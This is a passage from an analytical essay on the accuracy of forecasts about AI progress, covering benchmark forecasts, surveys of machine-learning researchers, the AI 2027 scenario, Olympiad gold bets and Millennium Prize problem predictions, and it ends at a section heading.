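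The forecasts were well calibrated overall, meaning that events given a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time. The economist Alex Tabarrok wrote, "Can't beat that," in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026). But good overall calibration can hide biases that cancel out, as the pooled test did in the Metaculus tournament. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), the platforms overestimated the chances of events involving technology, military conflict and international relations, and underestimated those involving elections.

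Technology is the closest of these areas to AI, and the crowds expected too much to happen in it. But the category is broad, and a market on whether a company will release a phone by June has little to do with whether forecasters understand language models. The study is decent evidence against a general tendency to underestimate technological change, but it provides very little evidence about forecasts of benchmark scores.

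Gilead's team and Dillon both found that crowds expected too many events to happen, and the Good Judgment Project's data on ordinary forecasters show the same pattern. The form of the questions may partly explain this. A yes-or-no question often requires a particular thing to happen, under particular rules, before a deadline, and many things can prevent that. A question about the record score on a benchmark has fewer restrictions, because any laboratory can set the record using any permitted method. Forecasters who think mainly about the most obvious route to a result would therefore tend to overestimate the chance of specific events and underestimate record scores. None of these studies tested this explanation, but it would account for both errors without assuming that forecasters hold a fixed belief about the speed of AI.

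### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest's survey from around the start of 2025 is a better test of whether people who follow AI closely still underestimated its progress. Half of the 421 respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% expected this by 2040. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Of those with experience in AI, 80% had five years or less. This group should not have underestimated benchmark scores if expecting rapid progress is enough to prevent that error.

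Epoch AI compared the median forecasts for five benchmarks with the year-end scores. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that human experts' performance equals 1. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a system can fix real software problems, Cybench uses tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions, and OSWorld tests simple computer use.

| Benchmark | Record at the start | Median forecast | Result | Signed error | 80% intervals that contained the result |
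|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 | 86.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 | 76.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 | 85.8% |

The records for RE-Bench, FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified include results from OpenAI's o3 model, announced in December 2024. The interval figure for OSWorld may be slightly wrong, because Epoch AI later corrected the result from 66.3%.

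Four of the five forecasts were too low, but at least four would be too low 19% of the time by chance alone. The actual gain was 1.74 times the gain implied by the median forecast on Cybench and 1.35 times on OSWorld, but only 0.56 times on SWE-bench Verified. On the other two benchmarks, it was almost exactly as expected. The forecasts lean slightly towards underestimating progress, but far less than on MATH in 2021.

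Respondents were also reasonably good at judging their own uncertainty. Between 127 and 149 people gave usable 80% intervals for each benchmark, and on average 81% of those intervals contained the result. The Hypermind crowd did much worse in 2022, when its 90% intervals missed the results for both MATH and MMLU. However, all the intervals for a benchmark were checked against the same result, so a single surprise could have changed the average substantially. The people who gave intervals may also have been more careful than those who didn't.

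#### An accurate median from two wrong ones

FrontierMath looks like the group's best forecast because early forecasts that were too low happened to balance later ones that were too high, which made the combined median almost perfect. The record was 2% when the survey opened, and o3 raised it to about 24% within a month or so of the benchmark's release. The median of the forecasts made before o3 was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median of those made afterwards was about 10% too high. Later respondents seem to have taken the jump as a sign of more to come, but progress for the rest of 2025 was a little slower than they expected.

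The survey's forecasters were still much closer than the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, most of whose members apparently expected less than 32% even by the end of 2026. Some of the difference may come from the starting point, because the survey quoted OpenAI's score for o3, while Epoch AI never measured more than 18.7% for the same model. Even so, not everyone who follows AI closely underestimated scores on this benchmark, and those who came closest had chosen to take a survey about rapid progress.

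The other results are also imprecise, so a forecast error of a few points on RE-Bench or OSWorld means little. RE-Bench's final score came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thought newer models from Anthropic or OpenAI might have done better. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July, so the scores at the start and end of the year aren't strictly comparable.

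#### Short and long timelines

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The later group's accuracy scores averaged +0.059 and the earlier group's averaged −0.014, while individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

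Groups can be equally accurate and still make different errors. The short-timeline respondents would have done better where progress was fast, as on Cybench, and worse where it was slow, as on SWE-bench Verified. Over only five benchmarks, these differences roughly cancelled. The results are therefore no reason to trust either group more on when human-level AI will arrive.

A person can also expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think human-level AI is decades away, if they don't believe benchmarks measure what matters. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued for timelines of several decades. Someone with that view could forecast every benchmark correctly and still learn little about whose timeline is right.

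#### Revenue, risk and public concern

The largest error was on revenue. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

The survey's outdated starting figure explains a good part of this error. The figure was $4.7 billion and used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but by December OpenAI and Anthropic alone were at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure. The same multiple of $6.4 billion would have been about $22 billion, still more than $8 billion too low, so respondents also underestimated how fast revenue would grow.

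This result is evidence against the view that only sceptics underestimate AI. It also differs from the pattern in the Metaculus tournament, where forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but slightly overestimated economic indicators. Those indicators included the market value of large technology companies, which depends on much more than AI, so AI companies' revenue is probably the better measure of commercial progress.

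The same respondents overestimated public concern. They predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or technological advances as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. They also put the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. If the questions were independent and the forecasts calibrated, this would happen about 12% of the time, so the result is only mildly surprising. The ratings also depended on OpenAI's judgement of its own products.

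### A scenario that ran ahead of events

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, overestimated the pace of AI progress. It describes, month by month, how AI might automate its own development by 2027, and includes checkable numerical predictions. Lifland, one of its authors, had badly underestimated progress on MATH in 2021.

AI Futures Project, which produced the AI 2027 scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on the measures it could quantify was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a development the scenario placed a year after publication would take about a year and a half. The group's estimate later in 2026 was roughly 70% to 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them.

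Slow progress explains only part of the shortfall. One of the measures is how much AI speeds up software research, and the authors have since lowered their estimate of that speedup at the start of the scenario. Part of the gap on that measure therefore comes from a mistaken starting point, much like the revenue figure in the AI Digest survey. Revenue itself has grown faster than the scenario predicted. The authors consider public attention to AI their biggest error, and they too had expected more of it.

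A scenario also isn't a median forecast. Lifland's median date for artificial general intelligence was at one point around 2031, several years later than in the scenario. If the authors thought events would probably move more slowly than in the scenario, a pace of 65% is less of a failure than it looks. Still, these well-known rationalist-linked forecasters clearly published specific predictions that turned out too fast, and the people who graded them had a strong incentive to be lenient.

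### Whether the errors still share a direction

These results contradict the claim that forecasters generally underestimate AI progress. Crowds have expected more technological events and more growth in supercomputing than occurred, and *AI 2027* overestimated the pace of progress even on measures chosen to track AI.

The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that forecasts of *benchmark scores* made before about 2023 tended to be too low. The Metaculus tournament adds support because its benchmark questions covered more tests than MATH and MMLU, and its forecasts were too low, like those of the Hypermind crowd and both groups in the 2022 tournament. This isn't fully independent confirmation, because the forecasters probably shared many sources and scores on the different benchmarks rose partly because of the same advances in AI, but a single paper can't explain the pattern.

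By 2025 the bias was much smaller, at least among people who followed AI closely enough to answer a survey about it. For the median benchmark in the AI Digest survey, the actual gain was 1.06 times the forecast. *AI 2027*, written a few months later by people from much the same community, predicted far faster progress than occurred. Rationalist-linked forecasters probably raised their expectations after the surprises of 2022 and 2023, and some raised them too far. A fixed belief among them that progress would be slow can't explain both results.

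Self-selection makes it hard to tell how widely others made the same adjustment. Ajeya Cotra, who had written in 2023 about how badly forecasters underestimated language models, took part in the AI Digest survey and came third. A researcher who had never heard of those errors would have been less likely to see the survey.

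## Forecasts of dates: Olympiad gold, famous problems and surveys of researchers

A forecaster can predict the score AI will reach on a given date or the date it will reach a given score. Both predictions describe the same curve of progress, but errors in the first are measured in points and errors in the second in time. In 2021 the Hypermind crowd's forecasts implied that the MATH record would pass 50% around May 2025, but it did so in June 2022. The crowd's forecast was therefore 37.6 percentage points too low for that month, or about three years too late.

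Dates are also the natural way to forecast something that has no score, such as the solution of a famous problem. But unlike a question about a score, which can always be answered on the chosen day, a question about a date has no answer until the milestone arrives. Anyone who checks date forecasts before then has to be careful about which ones they count.

### Why achieved milestones look early

Suppose that in January 2020 a forecaster gave a median date of the end of 2024 for four AI milestones and the end of 2032 for eight others. Two of the four arrived by the end of 2024, and the other two still haven't. Of the eight, one arrived in 2025, one arrived in 2026, and two more will arrive before the end of 2032. Half of each set arrives by its median date, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated.

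Counting only the milestones that AI has reached can make a forecaster seem to have badly underestimated AI, because it leaves out the late ones. In December 2026 an observer finds four such milestones, all reached before their forecast dates, two of them by six years or more. The observer's list omits two milestones that were forecast to arrive by 2024 and didn't. It also can't include any late arrivals among the eight milestones forecast for 2032, because that date hasn't passed yet.

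The remedy is to take every milestone whose median date has passed and count how many have happened. Here two of the four have happened, which is the number expected from a calibrated forecaster. If the forecaster also gave probabilities for earlier dates, the observer can use the other eight milestones too. If each of those had a one in four chance of happening by the end of 2026, the forecaster would expect two of them to happen by then.

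Many forecast dates in AI have passed without the predicted achievement, though they are easy to forget. Todd found that AI company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and that readers would have done well to interpret their "six months" as six to 18 months. AI Futures Project has calculated that, at 65% of the pace in its scenario, the takeoff it placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

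### Surveys of machine-learning researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016 (352 respondents), 2022 (738), 2023 (2,778) and 2024 (more than 1,000). These surveys are the best record of what ordinary researchers, rather than forecasters who know the field, expected. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the 2023 team wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had published at six leading venues. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 15% of those invited took part.

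*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review, warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) compared samples of people who did and didn't answer the 2023 survey. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and those with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. The survey therefore probably underrepresents people from the companies that build the strongest models. These differences in response rates may not matter much, since citation counts had no significant effect on when respondents expected human-level AI.

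#### Scoring the 2016 forecasts

The 2016 survey covered 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry, winning at poker and writing simple Python code. Respondents estimated how many years it would take for each task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

Levermore (2023) checked the forecasts in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. To allow for the year in the definition, Levermore treated a forecast as due if its date fell within five and a half years of the survey. Ten of the tasks had happened, while the respondents' probabilities implied about nine. Readers can also use Levermore's published table and working to separate the tasks whose median dates had passed from the rest.

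| | Tasks | Expected by early 2023 | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median date had passed | 8 | about 5 | 4 |
| Median date still ahead | 24 | about 4 | 6 |

There is little sign that the researchers were too cautious when the count includes the four tasks whose median dates passed without their being achieved. Counting only the ten achieved tasks would make the researchers look too cautious, because six of those came before their median dates. The numbers are small, and some judgements were difficult. Levermore's 90% confidence interval for the number of tasks achieved runs from 7 to 15.

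The four overdue tasks were playing StarCraft, playing Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes and folding laundry. Five of the six tasks achieved early involved language or code: transcribing speech, writing Python, explaining a game's moves, answering open-ended questions and answering questions with no settled answer. So researchers in 2016 overestimated progress in games and robotics and underestimated it in language. The Hypermind crowd's two large misses in 2022 were also on language tests, while its forecasts for vision were fairly close. Both groups seem to have underestimated language models more than AI in general.

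Levermore also checked whether the researchers would have scored better if they had all been more or less optimistic. Their Brier score was 0.21. It would have worsened to about 0.27 if every date had been 1.5 times further away, and to 0.29 if every date had been 1.5 times closer. This is decent evidence that they had no large overall bias up to early 2023. It's much weaker evidence of skill, because someone who gave every task a 31% chance, the share that happened, would also have scored about 0.21. Levermore's method rounded most probabilities down, which probably made the researchers look somewhat less skilful than they were.

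The verdict may also depend on when the forecasts are checked. By August 2026, ten years after the survey, 28 of the 32 median dates had passed. If about half of those 28 tasks are now feasible, the researchers' medians were about right. Ten had been achieved by February 2023, so four more would make half, and translation and school essays are obvious candidates. A new count would probably show that the researchers had expected progress to be slower than it was. Two of the four remaining dates are for mathematics, where respondents expected the longest waits: 35 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for university students, and 50 years to routinely produce theorems fit for top journals.

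#### How the wording changes the answer

Levermore used the answers of respondents who had to name a year for each probability. Others had to give a probability for each of several years, and they tended to expect slower progress. For example, people who named years gave AI an even chance of writing a US Top 40 song within ten years, while people who gave probabilities put the chance at 27.5%. But in a sample of ten tasks, Levermore found this difference in five, no difference in three and the opposite in two.

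The difference between the two ways of asking was very large for human-level AI. Grace and colleagues define "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023, respondents asked to name years gave it a 50% chance within 17 years, while those asked for probabilities reached 50% only at 34 years. Grace and colleagues don't know which way of asking is more accurate, so they weight both equally.

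The combined forecast moved even more, from 2047 to 2116, when the same survey asked about automating every *occupation* instead of every *task*. The 2026 review treats this gap as a framing effect. Grace and colleagues think that is likely if respondents took both questions to describe the same event, but note that some may have been considering when employers would adopt AI, despite instructions to consider only feasibility.

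Even when the wording of the question is fixed, analysts must turn each person's three answers into a full distribution and then combine the distributions. Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement. There is no single date that "AI researchers" expected, and the form of the question alone could produce an error of ten or fifteen years on human-level AI.

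Changes between rounds are more reliable, because the questions stayed almost the same. The combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in 2022, and then to 2047 in 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Forecasts for 21 of the 32 narrow tasks moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average change was one year. Like the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, the researchers raised their expectations after seeing new results.

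Respondents' forecasts for mathematical research barely changed. Grace and colleagues compared the 2022 and 2023 answers statistically and found an average difference of less than a tenth of a year for proving publishable theorems. The MATH record rose by more than 60 points between early 2022 and the 2023 survey, but respondents apparently didn't think that solving competition problems brought AI much closer to doing research.

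Google announced Minerva around the time of the 2022 survey, so some respondents had already seen the start of this rise when they gave their earlier answers.

### Olympiad gold

AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. By 2022, forecasters from several communities had estimated the probability of this, but their questions differed in wording and deadline.

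According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave this outcome a 2.3% chance and experts gave it 8.6%. These are presumably the probabilities of a win by 2025, since participants forecast the year in which AI would win gold.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, had argued about the same event in November 2021. Christiano set out their positions a few months later in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. For the event to count, an AI built before the contest had to win gold within the usual time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky rejected a requirement that the AI be open-sourced before the contest, because that would exclude a capable system whose developer had not released it.

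| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Deadline | Probability of gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | June to October 2022 | 2025 | 2.3% |
| Tournament experts | June to October 2022 | 2025 | 8.6% |
| Christiano | November 2021 | 2025 contest | 8% at most |
| Yudkowsky | November 2021 | 2025 contest | 16% at least |

The bet covered four contests, but only three remained when the tournament ended. If a win were equally likely in each contest, Christiano's 8% over four would become about 6% over three, and Yudkowsky's 16% about 12%. The adjustment should be smaller, because both men presumably thought a win in 2025 much more likely than one in 2022. With or without the adjustment, the superforecasters were the most sceptical, although they gave their final forecasts after Minerva's jump on MATH and the other two gave theirs before it.

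None of the forecasters in the table thought gold was likely, but some people outside it did. A user opened a market on the bet on Manifold, a site where people trade with play money. One commenter pushed the price down from 58% to 40%, and another put the chance at 30%. These are the views of a few people on a new market, but they show that the rationalist-linked community had no common forecast.

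Christiano and a commenter also disagreed about what machine-learning researchers would forecast. The commenter thought most people in deep learning would give a probability above 16%, while Christiano guessed that most AI academics would agree with him. Steinhardt's low opinion of the median researcher's forecasts fits Christiano's guess better, but neither Christiano nor the commenter had a survey.

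#### What one gold medal can show

Christiano proposed scoring the bet in bits. The forecaster who gave the actual outcome a higher probability would gain the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Yudkowsky gave gold twice the probability that Christiano did, so he gained one bit when an AI won it. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit, because he gave that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky gave it 84%.

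By the same rule, the tournament's experts gained 1.9 bits on the superforecasters. If there had been no gold medal, the superforecasters would have gained 0.1 bits on the experts. A forecaster who gives a very low probability risks a large loss for a small gain, which is reasonable only if the low probability is right. One result isn't enough to show that the probability was wrong. Christiano thought it would be reasonable for people not to change their opinion of either man much, since neither had studied the question carefully.

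The medal is not independent of the benchmark results, either. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* describes Google's gold-level performance as realising a potential already visible in earlier models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was available before the contest, solved one medium-difficulty problem when given four attempts, and earned substantial partial credit on two easier ones. Forecasters who had underestimated language models on MATH in 2022 were therefore likely to get the date of Olympiad gold wrong too, for largely the same reason.

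The contest's format adds some luck. The contest is held once a year, so a system that becomes good enough in August can't be tested there until the following July. Christiano noted that some years' problems suit machines unusually well, and that a contestant can sometimes win gold by solving only four of the six. He had first tried to forecast whether an AI would solve the hardest problem, which he gave a 4% chance, but commenters pointed out that a specialised program might solve that problem easily.

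#### Open-source gold

Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) forecasts a similar event, but with the requirement that Yudkowsky rejected. In early 2025 its median was April 2026, and half the probability lay between February 2025 and March 2028. By mid-2025 the median had moved to June 2026, according to a list on another Metaculus page. The same list gives January 2026 for gold by a publicly available language model.

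OpenAI's winning model was experimental and unreleased, so it met neither condition. The open-source question was narrower than a question about any AI, and treating the two as the same would make Metaculus users look almost a year too slow in mid-2025. The difference between their two medians suggests they expected open-source systems to lag about five months behind public ones.

Rules about time and format could also change the result. The Manifold market's rules gave a system 4.5 hours for each day's problems and did not allow a translation into formal language to make the problems easier. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reports that the start-up Harmonic published formal proofs for five of the six problems in 2025, but that such systems needed specially written questions and days to answer them. They would have missed the market's time limit. When OpenAI announced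 its result, one commenter on the bet doubted that it counted yet. The market later resolved to "yes", and Christiano agreed.

### Famous open problems

Forecasts for research mathematics gave later dates. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked when AI, given a list of long-standing open problems, would be able to solve one without further human input. Their examples included the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 27 years, or by about 2050. A year of rapid progress apparently did not bring the expected date closer. According to Todd, the median in the December 2024 survey, which AI Impacts published in 2026, was about 2054.

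Todd writes that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Formal validation could take several years. Todd adds that by October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. If the Navier–Stokes solution holds, the 2023 respondents overestimated the wait by a factor of about nine, and the 2024 respondents by a factor of about seventeen. Framing can't explain errors this large, because even if the wording had doubled the 2023 figure, the corrected forecast of 13 or 14 years would still have been more than four times the actual wait.

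A median date can exaggerate how surprised a group should be. In 2016 the median researcher expected AI to take 50 years to produce publishable theorems routinely, but gave it a 10% chance of doing so within ten years, by 2026. If the results of autumn 2026 meet that description, the median date was 40 years too late, but the results still fall at about the edge of what those researchers considered plausible.

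The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked for probabilities directly, so its forecasts avoid this problem. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, collected in August and September 2025. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Superforecasters, members of the public and every category of expert gave broadly similar forecasts.

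The groups' forecasts were similar, but members of the same group disagreed widely. A quarter of the experts gave at least an even chance of a solution by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. Whether someone was a superforecaster or a computer scientist was a poor guide to their forecast. Every group's median was too low, but many members had considered an early solution quite likely.

The panel's event was easier than the one in the researchers' surveys, because success by a human mathematician with substantial help from AI would count. That explains part of the gap between the forecasts. If the panel's probability rose steadily between 2030 and 2040, it would reach 50% in about 2037, some 17 years before the researchers' median.

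Some panel members gave low forecasts partly because of the Clay Institute's rules, which require at least two years between publication of a solution and the award of a prize. The only prize so far came more than seven years after publication. Forecasters who thought the question depended on an award could reasonably have considered 2027 almost impossible, however good AI became. The 10% may therefore understate how likely the panel thought a mathematical solution was.

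Todd was slightly less optimistic than the median expert about mathematical research, forecasting 7% by December 2027, but had expected more progress than most of the panel on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. Todd attributes the miss partly to expecting a larger gap than there was between solving hard problems with known answers and coming up with new ideas.

A few people expected an early solution. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 prediction "pure fantasy". Panel members who gave high probabilities often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, within a year or a year and a half. People later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. OpenAI announced its solution about two months after that period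 ended. The DeepMind statement was public well before the panel answered, so people could have foreseen a solution in 2026.

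## What forecasters' written reasons reveal

Some forecasters wrote down their reasons. These are the most direct evidence of assumptions the groups may have shared, because a forecast that turns out too low doesn't show why the forecaster expected so little.

Few written reasons are available. Most of the Hypermind crowd gave only numbers, so the published reasons for the 2021 MATH forecasts come mainly from Lifland and Steinhardt, who both blog about forecasting. Only a few dozen of the 421 people in AI Digest's survey explained their benchmark forecasts, according to Epoch AI. Of the 33 who explained their revenue forecast, 22 gave vague reasons, such as extending past trends without saying which ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel has far more material, with over 460,000 words from experts in the first three surveys, but the average expert explanation was only 92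 words, according to Murphy and colleagues.

The timing of written reasons also matters. Reasons written before the outcome may be excuses for a number the forecaster chose by feel, but they can't reflect knowledge of the answer. Lifland explained his MATH error in July 2022, when everyone interested in the test already knew what Minerva had done and how. In hindsight, people can usually find an explanation for any one miss. In a review for Open Philanthropy, Prieto suggests plausible causes for some of the largest Metaculus errors but finds no clear pattern behind them.

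### Staying close to the current score

In 2021 Steinhardt, a machine-learning expert, and Lifland, a rationalist-linked forecaster, gave much the same reason for doubting the crowd's MATH forecasts. Both noted that the record score was only 6.9% and that the problems looked very hard for AI. They wrote this before the outcome was known, although Lifland had already read what Steinhardt wrote.

A record score of 6.9% was weak evidence of slow progress, because researchers had barely started on the test. In *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020–2022*, Lifland concluded that he had given too little weight to how quickly AI tends to improve on new language benchmarks. His example was SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks on which AI passed the human score in about a year and a half.

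Hypermind's website may have made the forecasters' errors worse. A participant who commented on *AI forecasting two years in* recalled that the site plotted the current scores, and suspected that the plot led ill-informed forecasters to predict lower scores.

AI Digest's survey is more useful here because the record changed while it was open. Forecasts submitted after OpenAI announced o3 were generally higher, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*. A jump in the record is a good reason to raise a forecast, so this alone doesn't show a mistake. But Epoch AI found that some people who gave low forecasts for SWE-bench Verified had reasoned from an outdated record of 55%, when o3 had already reached 71.7%. Even so, the group's median forecast was too high, so starting from the current score doesn't always lead people to underestimate progress.

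### Whether log-odds rescue the MATH forecast

Percentage points can make progress from a low score look smaller than it is, and log-odds correct for this. The log-odds of a score *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). They are −2.60 for the MATH record of 6.9%, −1.93 for the crowd's forecast of 12.7%, and 0.01 for Minerva's 50.3%.

In log-odds, the crowd's forecast for June 2022 implied a rise of about 0.67, but the record rose by about 2.61, or 3.9 times as much. In percentage points, the record rose 7.5 times as much as the crowd expected. The miss is smaller in log-odds but still very large.

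The crowd's forecasts for the later years are also easier to understand in log-odds.

| Period ending | Forecast rise in points | Forecast rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 5.8 | 0.67 |
| June 2023 | 8.3 | 0.60 |
| June 2024 | 10 | 0.52 |
| June 2025 | 21 | 0.88 |

In 2021 Steinhardt was struck that the crowd expected progress to accelerate. Measured in log-odds, however, the crowd had forecast fairly steady progress, with a total rise of 2.68 by June 2025. Minerva achieved nearly all of that rise in the first year.

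Forecasting steady progress was sensible. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) examined models across a 100,000-fold range of computing power and found that overall scores rose fairly smoothly with scale, consistent with an S-curve. A straight line in log-odds is an S-curve in percentages. The crowd seems to have predicted roughly the right shape but made the slope far too gentle.

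The crowd's error on MMLU looks larger in log-odds than in percentage points. Its forecast for June 2023 implied a rise of 5 points from 67.5%, but the actual rise was 18.9 points, 3.8 times as much. In log-odds, the forecast rise was 0.24 and the actual rise was 1.12, 4.7 times as much.

Todd says the scale is one reason his own forecasts in 2025 were too low. He hadn't fully appreciated that a jump from 2% to 4% is more like one from 10% to 20% than one from 10% to 12%. On FrontierMath, for example, OpenAI's o3 had raised the record from 2% to about 24%. A second jump of the same size would take it to 46% if measured in percentage points, but to 83% if measured in log-odds. Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026, and the record had reached 94% by September of that year, though on a revised version of the test.

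The scale matters more when making a forecast than when scoring one. Thinking in log-odds would probably have led Todd to a higher number, but the error in his forecast of 32% was about equally bad on either scale. A forecaster who uses log-odds still has to decide how many jumps like o3's to expect, and how soon.

### Scale, training and prompting

The paper that introduced MATH warned that, if trends continued, substantial progress would need "algorithmic improvements, rather than just scale". Planned Obsolescence quotes the warning and takes it to mean that good scores were far off. Other readers may well have read it the same way, but it's hard to show that forecasters relied on it. Steinhardt knew the argument because he co-wrote the paper.

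The warning was about which methods would work and included no date. A forecaster who took it as a reason to expect slow progress would have been badly wrong.

It was also a poor guide to MMLU, where GPT-4's record in 2023 came mainly from scaling up. Steinhardt also attributes more than half of that year's gain on MATH to GPT-4's size and general training. His estimate of what a larger model could do had held the amount of training data fixed, which he later called an oversight because developers usually train larger models on more data. Steinhardt, a machine-learning expert, had helped write the MATH paper, whose earlier extrapolation made the same simplification by considering only the number of parameters.

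Lifland attributed his errors on both tests mainly to underestimating the "low-hanging fruits of improvement" that researchers would pick once GPT-3 had made language models popular. This explanation fits the results best, because Minerva's methods were so ordinary.

Lifland wrote this in hindsight, but Steinhardt's group soon applied the same idea to a forecast. In July 2022, it examined Minerva's remaining weaknesses for *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*. It estimated that about 30% of the errors were calculation mistakes and that fixing them would add around 15 points to the test score. On at least 68% of the problems, a smaller version of Minerva produced a correct answer with sound reasoning at least once in 256 attempts, about 25 points more than voting achieved. A better way of choosing among answers could therefore raise the score a lot without making the model any better at mathematics.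 The group's forecast was only 3.4 points from the actual result.

### Expecting a speed-up to fade

Todd considers this a major cause of his early misses. At the start of 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast about halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. AI stayed on the faster trend. He also gave too little weight to further acceleration. He says he had corrected this and his mistake about scale by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved.

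Others had similar doubts. A reader of Steinhardt's July 2022 forecasts wondered whether "we've already eaten the easy scaling gains". In the first surveys of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the average expert gave a 28% chance that AI in 2030 would be only slightly better than it was at the time, and a 23% chance of rapid progress.

The 2022 tournament asked about the causes of progress as well as the scores. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares its answers with Epoch AI's estimates. (XPT is short for the tournament's name.)

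| Growth per year | Superforecasters | Experts | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% | 34% to 91% |
| Gain from better algorithms | 1.2 to 1.6 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times | 1.6 to 4.5 times |

The second row gives the factor by which better algorithms multiply the value of a fixed amount of computing power. The ranges aren't strictly comparable, because the tournament's are 90% intervals and Epoch AI's are 80% intervals, and the spending forecasts run to 2050. But superforecasters and experts both expected spending to grow far more slowly than Epoch AI did. The same model gave a median date for AI that transforms the economy of 2065 with the superforecasters' answers, 2052 with the experts' and 2036 with Epoch AI's. These results are the best evidence that the two groups shared an assumption about what drives progress, in addition to a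 tendency to give low scores.

Expecting a slowdown is often sensible, though. In a one-hour exercise after Minerva, Steinhardt calculated that the MATH record had been rising by about 2.9 points a month, which would have taken it to 85.1% by June 2023. He had seen that large early gains on a benchmark usually give way to slower progress, so he guessed that the pace would fall to about 60% of that. It fell to 55%. In the same exercise, he applied this reasoning to MMLU and expected 75% of the earlier pace, but the record rose at 131% of it.

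Extending the trend would not have been enough in every case either. Many respondents in the AI Digest survey reasoned that AI companies' revenue would keep growing two- or threefold a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold in 2025.

### Scores that laboratories might not publish

A record score counts only if someone reports it, so a forecaster can expect AI to become more capable and still expect the record not to change. AI Digest's respondents underestimated the top score on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, by 20 points. Many argued that a high score would look like evidence of dangerous hacking ability, which would bring AI companies more scrutiny and give them a reason not to report it. Epoch AI thinks the respondents overestimated this reluctance, and that some of them said the test was hard without extrapolating the existing trend.

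The general idea that unreported progress could hold down the official record was reasonable. In 2022 Steinhardt also allowed that laboratories might release better language models without testing them on MATH. A year later he found that several prompting methods looked likely to raise scores on MMLU, but nobody had formally documented the results, so they couldn't count, and this held the official record down.

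When forecasting OpenAI's official rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, many respondents argued that a model would struggle to help experts invent truly novel threats. But OpenAI's rules also allowed a higher rating if a model gave enough help to someone with basic training, and GPT-5.2 seems to have met that easier condition. The respondents may have been right about the condition they discussed and still have given too low a probability. Reluctance to report doesn't explain the low forecast, because it would have applied to the company's other risk ratings too.

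### Tails too narrow

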